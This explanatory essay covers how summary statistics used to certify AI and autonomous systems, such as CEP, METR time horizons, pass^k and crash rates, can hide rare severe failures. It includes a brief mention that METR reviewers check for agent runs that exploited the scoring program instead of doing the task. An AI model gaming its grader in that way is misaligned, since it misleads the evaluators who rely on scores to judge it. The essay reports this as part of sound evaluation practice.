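# Summary statistics in the certification of AI and autonomous systems, and the rare severe failures they hide

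## What a reliability claim has to state

Reliability is the ability of a system to do what its users require, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Engineers have long applied the idea to aircraft equipment and industrial safety software. Researchers now apply it to machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Examples include driverless cars, programs that read medical scans and chatbots that answer customers. Before such a system goes into use, a regulator, a buyer or the developer has to decide whether it is reliable enough.

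Much of the evidence for the certification decision consists of summary statistics, each a single number computed from many results, such as average accuracy on a test or crashes per million miles. These numbers may barely change when a system fails rarely but very badly. Certifiers worry most about severe failures, which cause harm of a kind that someone has classed in advance as unacceptable or nearly so, such as a death or an irreversible loss. A claim about severe failures needs several parts, which cannot all be given in one number.

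### The parts of a claim

Suppose a vendor advertises a program that summarises hospital records as "99% accurate". The reader cannot tell what the vendor counted. If it counted statements, and a typical summary holds twenty of them, then about 18% of summaries contain at least one mistake (supposing that mistakes fall independently). If it counted whole summaries, then 100 in every 10,000 are wrong, and those hundred could all be spelling slips or could all be invented drug allergies. A complete claim, with invented figures, might read:

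> Version 4.2 of the summariser, with the prompts, document search and filters in use on 1 March, made a severe error in 2 of 10,000 summaries. We drew the summaries at random from adult inpatient records at four hospitals. A severe error is an invented, omitted or altered drug, allergy or diagnosis that two clinicians agree could have changed treatment. The 95% upper confidence bound on the severe error rate is 6.3 per 10,000 summaries.

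| Part | Question it answers | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| System version | What exactly did the assessor test? | Version 4.2 with its settings of 1 March |
| Failure class | Which failures count, and who judges? | Treatment-changing errors, judged by two clinicians |
| Exposure | Over how much use? | 10,000 summaries |
| Operating conditions | In which situations? | Adult inpatients at four hospitals |
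| Failure rate | How often did it fail? | 2 per 10,000 summaries |
| Confidence | How much higher could the true rate be? | 6.3 per 10,000, at 95% confidence |

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reduce the list to three requirements: a failure definition, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. The six rows divide the same content further because each can be wrong separately.

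The version matters because a deployed AI product is more than its model. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, counts the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), document retrieval, filters and request routing as parts of the system under test. Chen and colleagues, whom he cites, found that ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only months apart. Pan and colleagues conclude that whoever changes a prompt, model, tool or workflow must document the change and retest whatever it affects. How much to retest is less settled. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes listing the components that each piece of evidence depends on, so that a new model invalidates only the tests that relied on the old one. He has not yet tested whether this leads to better decisions.

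The failure class needs a definition and a procedure for recognising failures, which software engineers call an oracle. Both are harder to pin down for a chatbot than for a valve. Zhao cites experiments by Zhou and colleagues on several families of language model. The versions trained to follow instructions answered correctly more often, but they also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers, some of which human judges missed. An assessor therefore has to decide whether declining to answer is a failure and find out how many failures the judges overlook. Pan and colleagues count declining as a success if the system declines because it lacks support for an answer, and they count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound. An assessor who looks only at final answers would compute a different failure rate from the same records.

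A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use over which they occurred. Public reports of AI incidents rarely record exposure, so Pan and colleagues use them to classify causes but not to compute rates. Counting faults in the code is no substitute for measuring the failure rate, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would cut the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would cut it by 0.2.

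A dispute in Texas involved missing definitions of this sort. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patient records and, according to Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one per 100,000 (a hallucination is content the model made up). A hospital would need to know whether the rate is per 100,000 words, statements or summaries, and what makes a hallucination severe. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*; the company denied any wrongdoing. Under the settlement, described in Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), Pieces must disclose what any such metric means and how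 it arrived at the figure.

Operating conditions are the range and mix of situations for which someone makes the claim. The mix matters as much as the range, and the mathematics makes this plain. For a system that answers separate requests, Zhao gives the probability of a dangerous failure on the next request as

p = Σ P(x) · F(x),

where the sum runs over every possible request x, P(x) is the share of use that request x makes up, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails dangerously on x and 0 if it does not. Two customers of the same program have the same F and different P, so they have different failure probabilities. In one evaluation that Zhao cites, the model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions resembled the first set nine times in ten would see about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%.

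A reliability claim applies only under the conditions it states. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a medical imaging system that developers train on a university hospital's patients and then install in a hospital with a very different patient population, such as military veterans. Learning methods tend to achieve a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases, so the error rate rises wherever those cases become common. The same volume notes that a car allowed to drive itself only in daylight and dry weather has to detect darkness and rain, and if it does so with a learned component, that component will sometimes be wrong too.

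### The statistics on a list of ten errors

Suppose a delivery drone lands ten times and its operator measures how far each landing is from the centre of the pad. The distances are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.4 and 15 metres.

The mean is the sum divided by the number of values: 20 metres over ten landings, or 2.0 metres. Nine of the ten landings were closer than that. The median is the middle value, or the point halfway between the two middle values when the list has an even length, and here it is 0.5 metres. A percentile is the value at or below which a given percentage of the results fall. The 90th percentile of the list is 1.4 metres, since nine of the ten misses are that size or smaller. (Software packages interpolate in slightly different ways, so on a list this short they may give different answers.)

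The tail is the rare, extreme end of the distribution, which here means the landing that missed by 15 metres. Tails are hard to assess because a sample often contains no tail events. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares the problem to working out lottery payoffs from a million tickets. The sample will probably contain no million-dollar prize, although the big prizes matter most to players. He calls a severe car crash an inverse lottery win. Rare events are also so varied that their combined risk may be significant even when the risk from each is negligible.

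Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst given fraction of cases. For the worst fifth of the landings it is the average of 1.4 and 15, or 8.2 metres; for the worst tenth it is 15 metres. Srivastava writes the general form as

ES = E[L | L ≥ VaR],

the expected loss L given that the loss is at least VaR, the "value at risk", which marks where the worst fraction begins. He would report the figure only where there is a defensible distribution of losses to compute it from. Elsewhere he asks for a written stress scenario, meaning a severe but plausible event with its assumptions listed and no probability attached.

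An upper confidence bound accounts for the small size of the sample. Suppose the operator has defined a severe failure as a miss of more than 10 metres, which puts the drone in the road. The drone failed severely once in ten landings, an observed rate of 10%, but the true rate could be a good deal higher because ten landings are few. A standard calculation gives a 95% upper bound of about 39%, meaning that if the true rate were higher than that, ten landings would include at most one severe failure less than 5% of the time. The 95% describes the procedure, which gives a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of uses, and is not the probability that this drone's true rate is under 39%. If none of the ten landings had been a severe failure, the bound would still have been about 26%.

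The calculation assumes that the landings are independent and were made in the conditions in which the drone will operate. Zhao warns that 2,000 related tests, such as successive turns of the same conversations, can provide much less information than 2,000 unrelated ones, and an assessor who ignores this will compute a bound that is too low.

### Severity classes

Aviation has the most fully developed severity scale. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, sets it out in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for makers of large airplanes.

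| Class | Effect on the airplane | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety or operation | Inconvenience |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or function | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or function | Distress and possibly injuries, significantly more work for the crew |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin or function | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew, or a crew too burdened to rely on |
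| Catastrophic | Normally loss of the airplane | Two or more deaths |

Each class above the lowest has its own allowed frequency, from on the order of one in a thousand flight hours for minor failures down to one in a billion for catastrophic ones. Separately, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe. The classes cover lost safety margin as well as injuries, so an airplane that lands safely after losing much of its margin has still had a major or hazardous failure, and the near miss enters the record. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, uses a narrower scale that grades the injury a hazard could cause from S0 to S3, according to the automotive consultancy Kugler Maag. It rates how often the situation arises on a separate scale.

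A failure count that merges severity classes cannot support a safety claim. Two airplane systems could each fail 100 times in a million flight hours, one with only minor failures and the other with 99 minor failures and one catastrophe. The second system's catastrophic failure rate would be a thousand times the allowed figure. The merged count can even fall while the danger grows, if engineers fix fifty minor faults and introduce one deadly one.

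The same problem arises with AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as editing files or issuing refunds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that a success rate counts a harmless formatting error and a deleted file equally as failures. They left safety out of their overall reliability score for 15 models because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. Their separate safety score still partly merges severity classes. It weights a low-severity violation at 0.25 and a high-severity one at 1, so an agent with four low-severity violations gets the same score as an agent with one high-severity violation on the same number of tasks. For one of their two benchmarks, they also publish the breakdown of violations by severity that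 a certifier would want.

AI has no common severity scale like the one in aviation. Pan and colleagues say the field still needs a standard set of failure types with severity classes. Until one exists, anyone making a reliability claim has to define the scale they use. Zhao does this for an imaginary customer-support chatbot, where the severe class includes materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account details and false reports that a problem is solved. He would accept a version only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of such a failure in one billing conversation is below 2.5%, a figure he offers only as an illustration.

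### Certificates, release decisions and benchmark scores

People cite certificates, developers' release decisions and benchmark scores as proof that a system is reliable, but these are based on different evidence and address different questions.

A certificate records a finding, by a body other than the developer, that something meets written requirements. In aviation, the FAA makes this finding for one airplane design at a time, and the evidence must hold for airplanes that the maker builds to the approved design and that operators fly and maintain by approved procedures. Meeting the numerical frequencies is, in the FAA's words, "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance, because the agency also relies on engineering judgement. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI, applies instead to an organisation's management system, as Srivastava notes. A company can therefore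 hold that certificate without anyone having measured how often its products fail.

A release decision is the developer's own judgement that a system may go into use. Srivastava asks organisations to keep this decision separate from the test result and from the assessment of what that result supports, so that nobody mistakes a passed test for an authorisation. He also grades evidence by who produced it, from the team that built the system up to an outside party with no commercial stake in the outcome. Even if a release decision rests on excellent evidence, an outsider who cannot see that evidence learns only that the developer was satisfied.

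A benchmark score is a system's result on a fixed set of test tasks. Zhao likens many benchmarks to driving practice, in which the instructor keeps returning to the hard manoeuvres. A driving exam tries to resemble ordinary driving, and an estimate of reliability likewise needs test tasks in the same proportions as in real use. Small details of the test can also affect the score. Sclar and colleagues, whom Zhao cites, found that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

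The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has addressed part of the problem. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar questions. NIST has also begun to score models on test data that developers cannot see, which keeps the answers out of the training data, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (July 2026). The results are still benchmark scores, which NIST offers to help developers understand how their models perform.

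Who certifies depends on the product. The FAA certifies each aircraft type in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency does so in the EU. American car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and a regulator can order recalls afterwards. European authorities approve each vehicle type before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration clears or approves most medical devices of moderate or high risk. In the EU, these devices are certified by notified bodies, which are independent organisations that governments designate. No authority in the United States or the EU certifies a general-purpose AI model before release. The developer decides whether to release it, though EU law requires developers to document their models and, for the most capable ones, to assess and reduce serious risks.

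## The summary numbers in use and what each one measures

Many of the reliability claims a certifier sees use one of four kinds of number. Armies accept weapons based on median miss distance, evaluators and forecasters track AI agents by their 50% time horizon, buyers compare agents by success rate, and road safety agencies count crashes per million miles. The people who compute these numbers have mostly been open about their limits, and their caveats show what a certifier still has to find out.

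### Circular error probable

Circular error probable (CEP) is the radius of a circle that half of a weapon's shots land inside, so it is the median miss distance. Peoble and Tulloh (2012), in *Characterizing Precision with Radial Miss Distance*, call it the traditional definition of accuracy. Analysts can measure the distance from the target or from the centroid, which is the average position of the impacts. Haggstrom's (1979) RAND paper, *Sequential tests for circular probable error*, uses the centroid. If a missile's shots all land within a few metres of one another, 100 metres east of the target, the CEP is a few metres measured from the centroid and about 100 metres measured from the target.

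Analysts often compute CEP from a model instead of sorting the misses. In the simplest version of the bivariate normal model, the sideways error and the long-or-short error are independent, and each follows a bell curve centred on the aim point with the same standard deviation σ. The share of shots that land within a distance r is then

F(r) = 1 − exp(−r² / 2σ²).

Setting F(r) to one half gives r = σ√(2 ln 2), or

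CEP = 1.177 σ.

The same formula gives the radius for any other share of shots. The circle that holds 90% of them has a radius of 1.82 times the CEP, and the 99% circle 2.58 times. If the model holds, a weapon with a CEP of 5 metres puts 99 shots in 100 within 13 metres, and a buyer can work out the full distribution of miss distances from the CEP alone. Without the model, the buyer can't tell from the CEP how far outside the 5-metre circle the other half of the shots land.

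Haggstrom's paper shows how a buyer can test a CEP requirement by firing. In a sequential test, the testers fire one round at a time and decide after each whether to accept the weapon, reject it or fire again, so they can stop early when a weapon is clearly good or clearly poor. He gives exact formulas for the probability that such a test accepts a weapon of a given true CEP and for the average number of rounds it takes. The formulas assume independent shots and a bivariate normal pattern.

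Peoble and Tulloh, who worked at the missile maker Raytheon, compared that pattern with simulated artillery fire. Unguided shells roughly followed it: one type had a CEP of 130 metres and a 90% radius of 257 metres. The pattern did not hold for shells with a correction kit, which steers the shell but cannot remove large errors. One such shell had a CEP of 7 metres and a 90% radius of 74 metres, so one in ten missed by more than 74 metres. The normal model would have put the 90% radius at about 13 metres and made a miss that large practically impossible. When they replaced the normal curve with one that matched both figures, the number of rounds needed to defeat a target rose by as much as 42%. They recommend stating the 90% radius alongside the CEP, and they report that the US Army's analysis agency agreed there was a problem. The results came from a generic computer model, and Raytheon had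 a commercial interest in the comparison because it made a precision shell. But the mismatch has a physical cause that would affect any guidance system that corrects small errors well and large ones badly.

The method of calculation also decides whether a wild miss affects the CEP. The ten drone landings listed earlier, nine within 1.4 metres and one at 15 metres, have a median miss of 0.5 metres. The normal model, with σ² estimated as half the average squared miss, gives a CEP of 4.0 metres, because squaring gives the one bad landing far more weight than the others. Discarding that landing as a malfunction lowers the CEP to 0.54 metres. A buyer could not infer from any of the three figures that one landing in ten ended in the road.

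CEP also doesn't measure whether the weapon chose the right target. An autonomous weapon that mistakes an ambulance for a tank and hits its centre has a miss distance of zero. US policy therefore requires other evidence. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023 version), requires realistic tests against adaptive adversaries, and designs that minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not intend to target. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or seek the operator's input. The directive sets no maximum rate of unintended engagements, so each programme has to argue what rate is low enough.

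### METR's 50% time horizon

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Its time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can handle by how long they take people. A 50% horizon of two hours means that METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent usually works several times faster than the person, so the horizon does not measure how long it can run unattended.

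METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the organisation updates, describes the calculation. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt its tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours, while the ordinary mean would be two and a half. For some tasks METR uses an expert's estimate instead. It then has the AI agent attempt each task six times. Programs score the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR (2026) enlarged the collection in January from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more.

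The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer. It can be written

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the predicted probability of success on a task of human length t, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Setting p(t) to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in November 2025, METR first published a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two values imply a β of about 0.58, and the curve then predicts 71% success on a one-hour task. Someone who gave the agent only one-hour jobs, all far inside its horizon, should expect more than a quarter of them to fail.

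One of the original METR paper's main authors has warned, in a note that METR published, that a 50% horizon of X hours does not mean people can delegate tasks shorter than X hours to an AI. Where reliability is critical and the output is hard to check, a task may be worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks and almost no scoring errors.

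The published intervals are wide. METR computes them by refitting the curve many times on random resamples of its data. For Opus 4.5, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left METR little basis for an upper limit. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

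On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal gives no interval for that figure, and after the experience with Opus 4.6 nobody should certify anything on it without one. The update also added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

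Resampling captures only part of the uncertainty, since the human times can also be wrong. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting the failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling rate barely changed in any version of the analysis, so the trend is much more robust than any one model's horizon.

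METR also assumes the shape of the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR's curve also has only two parameters, so a model's improvement on long tasks can tilt the whole curve and lower its 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short tasks. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) thought that its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, but could not rule out anything from no change to 50% higher. A certifier who uses the 80% horizon because it seems more cautious is relying on the part of the curve that METR's author describes as an afterthought.

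Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and clearly specified. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam converts such records into 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts for faulty or ambiguous requests, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, while a laboratory's own staff know the code and would finish much sooner. Naam allows up to a factor of ten for this, which still leaves a gap of three or four times.

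How much the 50% level matters depends on the decision. METR gives priority to evaluations that help to assess the risks of AI acting autonomously, where the concern is whether a system could do something dangerous at all. An agent that succeeds at a cyberattack half the time is dangerous enough. The psychologist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% bar does not address reliable performance (Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*). He is right when the decision is whether to rely on an agent, and METR's author agrees. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways in which its tasks differ from real ones, including that very few are "punishing". A horizon built on such tasks therefore gives little information about what happens when an agent errs where errors have serious consequences.

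### Success rates of AI agents

A success rate is the share of benchmark tasks that an agent completes. Developers quote it when they release a model, and buyers use it to choose between products. It usually comes from a single run of each task. With 100 tasks and a score of 70%, the 95% interval is about nine points either way, so the difference from a rival's 74% may be due to chance. The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. In OpenAI's internal records, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

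Running each task once does not show whether an agent would succeed again. Suppose two agents both score 60% on 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 60 and never the other 40, while agent B has a 60% chance on every task. Users can learn which tasks to give agent A, but they cannot rely on agent B for any of them.

The all-k measure separates the two agents by asking how often an agent succeeds on every one of k attempts at the same task. If pᵢ is the probability of success on task i and there are N tasks, then

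mean success rate = (1/N) Σ pᵢ

all-k success rate = (1/N) Σ pᵢᵏ.

With k = 8, agent A still scores 60% and agent B scores 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. Yao and colleagues introduced the measure as pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They found that GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, solved fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks on all eight attempts.

Real agents fall between A and B. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it made six attempts at every task and succeeded half the time on each mixed task, its mean success rate would be 50%. It would complete about 34% of tasks on all six attempts and about 66% on at least one. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of the three numbers. The highest, success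 on at least one attempt, makes sense only when someone can recognise the good attempt and the bad ones do no damage, unlike a payment sent to the wrong account.

An assessor can estimate a task's all-k rate from n runs, c of them successful, by dividing the number of ways to choose k of the c successful runs by the number of ways to choose k of all n runs. A task with five successes in six runs has an estimated all-2 rate of 10/15, or 67%, and an estimated all-6 rate of zero. With one run per task, the assessor can estimate only the all-1 rate.

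All-k success tests consistency more strictly than the plain success rate, but it is still a weak test for rare failures. If an agent fails disastrously once in 10,000 attempts, eight attempts at each task will catch that failure in about one task in 1,250. Neither measure grades failures by severity. Automatic scoring can also miss faults in runs that pass. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it.

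### Crashes per million miles

The crash rate is the number of crashes per mile driven. Road safety agencies use it to follow trends, and developers of driverless cars use it to argue that their vehicles are safer than human drivers. Police recorded roughly 6.1 million US crashes over about 3.2 trillion miles in 2023, or 1.9 per million miles, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. About 38,000 of those crashes were fatal, or one in 160. If the number of fatal crashes had doubled with everything else unchanged, the overall rate would have risen by about 0.6%, less than it might change in an ordinary year.

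A fleet's crash rate also depends on its mix of operating conditions. In an invented example, a fleet's cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million on city streets. The overall rate is 1.3 per million miles if the fleet does 90% of its driving on motorways, and 2.5 if it splits its miles evenly. A manager could nearly halve the fleet's crash rate by changing its routes.

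Definitions of a crash also vary. NHTSA estimates that about 60% of crashes that damage only property, and about a third of those that injure someone, are never reported to police. A driverless car's sensors record almost every contact, even a scraped bumper, so comparing raw rates would make the driverless car look worse than it is. The unit of counting also distorts comparisons. The national figure counts a collision between two cars once but includes both cars' miles, while an operator that divides its vehicles' crashes by their miles is computing a rate per vehicle, which is higher for the same driving. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, avoids some of these problems by publishing separate rates for crashes of different severity and comparing them with human driving in the same cities.

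The table's last column gives the largest share of results that could be disastrous while leaving the summary number about the same. The actual share is usually far smaller, but readers cannot tell that from the number.

| Number | Statistic | Exposure | Share that could be disastrous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular error probable | Median miss distance | Shots fired | Up to half, because shots outside the circle can land anywhere |
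| 50% time horizon | Task length at which a fitted curve crosses 50% success | Attempts at METR's tasks, six per task | About half of the attempts at tasks of that length |
| Mean success rate | Average of pass-or-fail results | Tasks, usually one attempt each | All failed attempts: 30% for an agent that scores 70% |
| All-k success rate | Average over tasks of the chance that k attempts all succeed | Tasks, k or more attempts each | All failed attempts: half for the GPT-5 example, which scores 34% at k = 6 |
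| Crashes per million miles | Number of crashes divided by distance | Miles driven | All recorded crashes, since a fatal one counts the same as a dented door |

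## How medians, averages and percentiles hide severe failures

Each kind of summary statistic leaves out something different about the worst results. Small calculations show how much harm can go missing.

### The median and the breakdown point

Suppose a guided weapon has a median miss of 10 metres and its misses follow the bivariate normal model. By the earlier CEP formula, the share of shots that land within r metres is then 1 − 2^(−(r/10)²). Suppose also that 5% of the shots lose guidance and land 2 kilometres from the target. The working shots make up the other 95%, so the circle that holds half of all shots must hold 0.5/0.95, or 52.6%, of the working ones. Its radius, which is the new median miss, is 10.4 metres. If only 1% of shots lose guidance, the median is 10.1 metres.

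| Shots that lose guidance | Median miss | 95% radius | Mean miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 m | 20.8 m | 10.6 m |
| 1% | 10.1 m | 21.5 m | 30.5 m |
| 4% | 10.3 m | 25.7 m | 90 m |
| 6% | 10.5 m | 2,000 m | 130 m |

The median would be the same if the lost shots had landed 200 kilometres away, since it depends only on how many shots fall on each side of it. Statisticians measure this property with the breakdown point, the smallest share of results that, if made arbitrarily bad, could push the statistic beyond any limit. The median's breakdown point is 50%, while the mean's is zero because one bad enough result can move it any distance, however large the sample.

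A high breakdown point is useful when extreme values are mistakes, such as a clerk typing 1,500 for 15. In a certification test, an extreme value may be the only record of a severe failure, and a statistic that resists extreme values can hide that failure from the certifier.

The 95th percentile breaks down once more than 5% of shots are lost. In the table, the 95% radius is only about 31 metres with 4.9% of shots lost, but 2 kilometres with 5.1% lost. A buyer who required a 95% radius under 35 metres would therefore accept a weapon that sends nearly one shot in twenty 2 kilometres astray. A higher percentile only lowers the threshold, since the 99% radius would still miss any failure that affects fewer than one shot in a hundred.

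### How averages trade frequency against severity

The mean depends on every result, but only through their total. For example, three systems might each perform 10,000 tasks. System A has 1,000 failures with a loss of 1 unit each, system B has one failure with a loss of 1,000 units, and system C has 100 failures with a loss of 10 units each. All three have a mean loss of 0.1 units per task.

| Statistic | System A | System B | System C |
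|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 99.99% | 99% |
| Median loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean loss | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 99th percentile of loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Largest loss | 1 | 1,000 | 10 |

The median and the mean are the same for all three systems. B looks best by success rate, and it beats A on the 99th percentile because its one disaster lies beyond that point. Expected shortfall ranks A ahead of B, because A's worst 100 tasks have a loss of 1 each, while B's worst 100 have a total loss of 1,000, or 10 on average.

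Expected shortfall is still an average, so it can hide severe failures within the fraction it covers. Over the worst 1% of tasks, B and C tie, although B's largest loss is a hundred times as large as any of C's. Over the worst 10%, all three systems score 1. A certifier has to match the fraction to the rarity of the failure that matters. For a disaster that happens once in 10,000 tasks, the fraction would be the worst 0.01%, and in a test of 10,000 tasks the expected shortfall would then be just the largest loss.

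Whether the equal means matter depends on who bears the loss. A large company that can easily absorb a loss of 1,000 loses the same amount on average whichever system it uses. If that loss would bankrupt a customer, or if the units measure injuries, few people would treat the three systems as interchangeable.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, make this argument about risk in general. They describe a risk by what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how much damage it would do. They consider the common formula "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Instead, they propose plotting a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. System A's curve is at 10% for a loss of 1 and zero for anything larger, while system B's stays at 0.01% up to a loss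 of 1,000. The mean summarises the whole curve, but they argue that "a single number is not a big enough concept" to convey the risk. They add that one curve is not enough either, because the probabilities are uncertain, and they include a category for scenarios that nobody has thought of.

### Bad subgroups in pooled results

An overall rate can also hide a group of cases in which the system does badly. Suppose a program reads 10,000 medical scans, 9,800 of adults and 200 of children, and each scan contains one tumour. The program misses 1% of the tumours in adults and 20% of those in children, which is 98 and 40 tumours respectively, so its overall miss rate is 1.38%. If it had missed only 1% of the tumours in children too, the overall rate would have been 1%, so the twentyfold difference between the groups adds less than half a percentage point.

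The overall miss rate can fall while the rate for a small group rises. If an update halves the miss rate for adults to 0.5% and doubles it for children to 40%, the program misses 49 tumours in adults and 80 in children. The overall rate still falls to 1.29%, so the developer could truthfully announce a better product.

Reporting each group separately exposes the problem, but it needs enough cases in each group. Suppose the program misses 1% of tumours in every one of 20 groups, and the assessor tests 200 scans from each. There is still about a 28% chance that at least one group will show a miss rate of 3% or more by luck. An assessor who finds one bad group among many should collect more scans from that group before drawing a conclusion. Naming the groups that matter before the test also limits the number of comparisons that can produce a false alarm.

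Agent benchmarks pool dissimilar tasks in the same way. GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that can browse the web and handle files, sorts its tasks into three levels of difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues found that every model they tested became less accurate as the tasks got harder, and that the gap between the best and weaker models widened substantially at the hardest level. A buyer whose work resembles the hardest level learns little from a score averaged over all three. Driverless-car crash rates that combine several cities have the same problem.

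### Heavy tails and the sample mean

The mean does reflect any severe failures that occur during a test, but a test may not contain any. Suppose system B's true rate of disaster is one in 10,000 tasks, its true mean loss is 0.1 per task, and an assessor tests it on 1,000 tasks. In about 90% of such tests, no disaster happens and the measured mean is zero. In the other 10%, at least one disaster happens and the measured mean is at least 1, which is ten times the true value. The average over many tests would be correct, but a certifier usually has only one test, and that test will probably make the system look safer than it is.

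The same bias appears when losses come in every size and have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme losses make up much of the total. A common model of such losses is a power law, where each doubling of loss size reduces the probability of a loss at least that large by the same factor. If the worst 20% of failures cause 80% of the loss under a power law, the worst 1% cause about 53% and the worst 0.01% about 28%. About nine in ten samples of 1,000 failures will contain none of the worst 0.01%. The mean loss in those samples is, on average, about 72% of the true mean.

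Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, measured the effect in the history of war. They collected 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties, and scaled the casualties to today's population. They fitted a heavy-tailed curve to the larger conflicts. Without a cap, the curve had an infinite mean. No war can kill more people than exist, so they capped casualties at the world's population, then 7.2 billion, and calculated the mean with that cap.

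For conflicts above 145,000 casualties, the recorded wars averaged 17.7 million casualties, while the mean of the capped curve was 36.9 million, about twice as high. With cut-offs from 50,000 to a million casualties, the ratio ranged from 2.88 down to 1.85. A later chapter by Taleb and Cirillo, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), puts the true mean at at least three times the recorded average.

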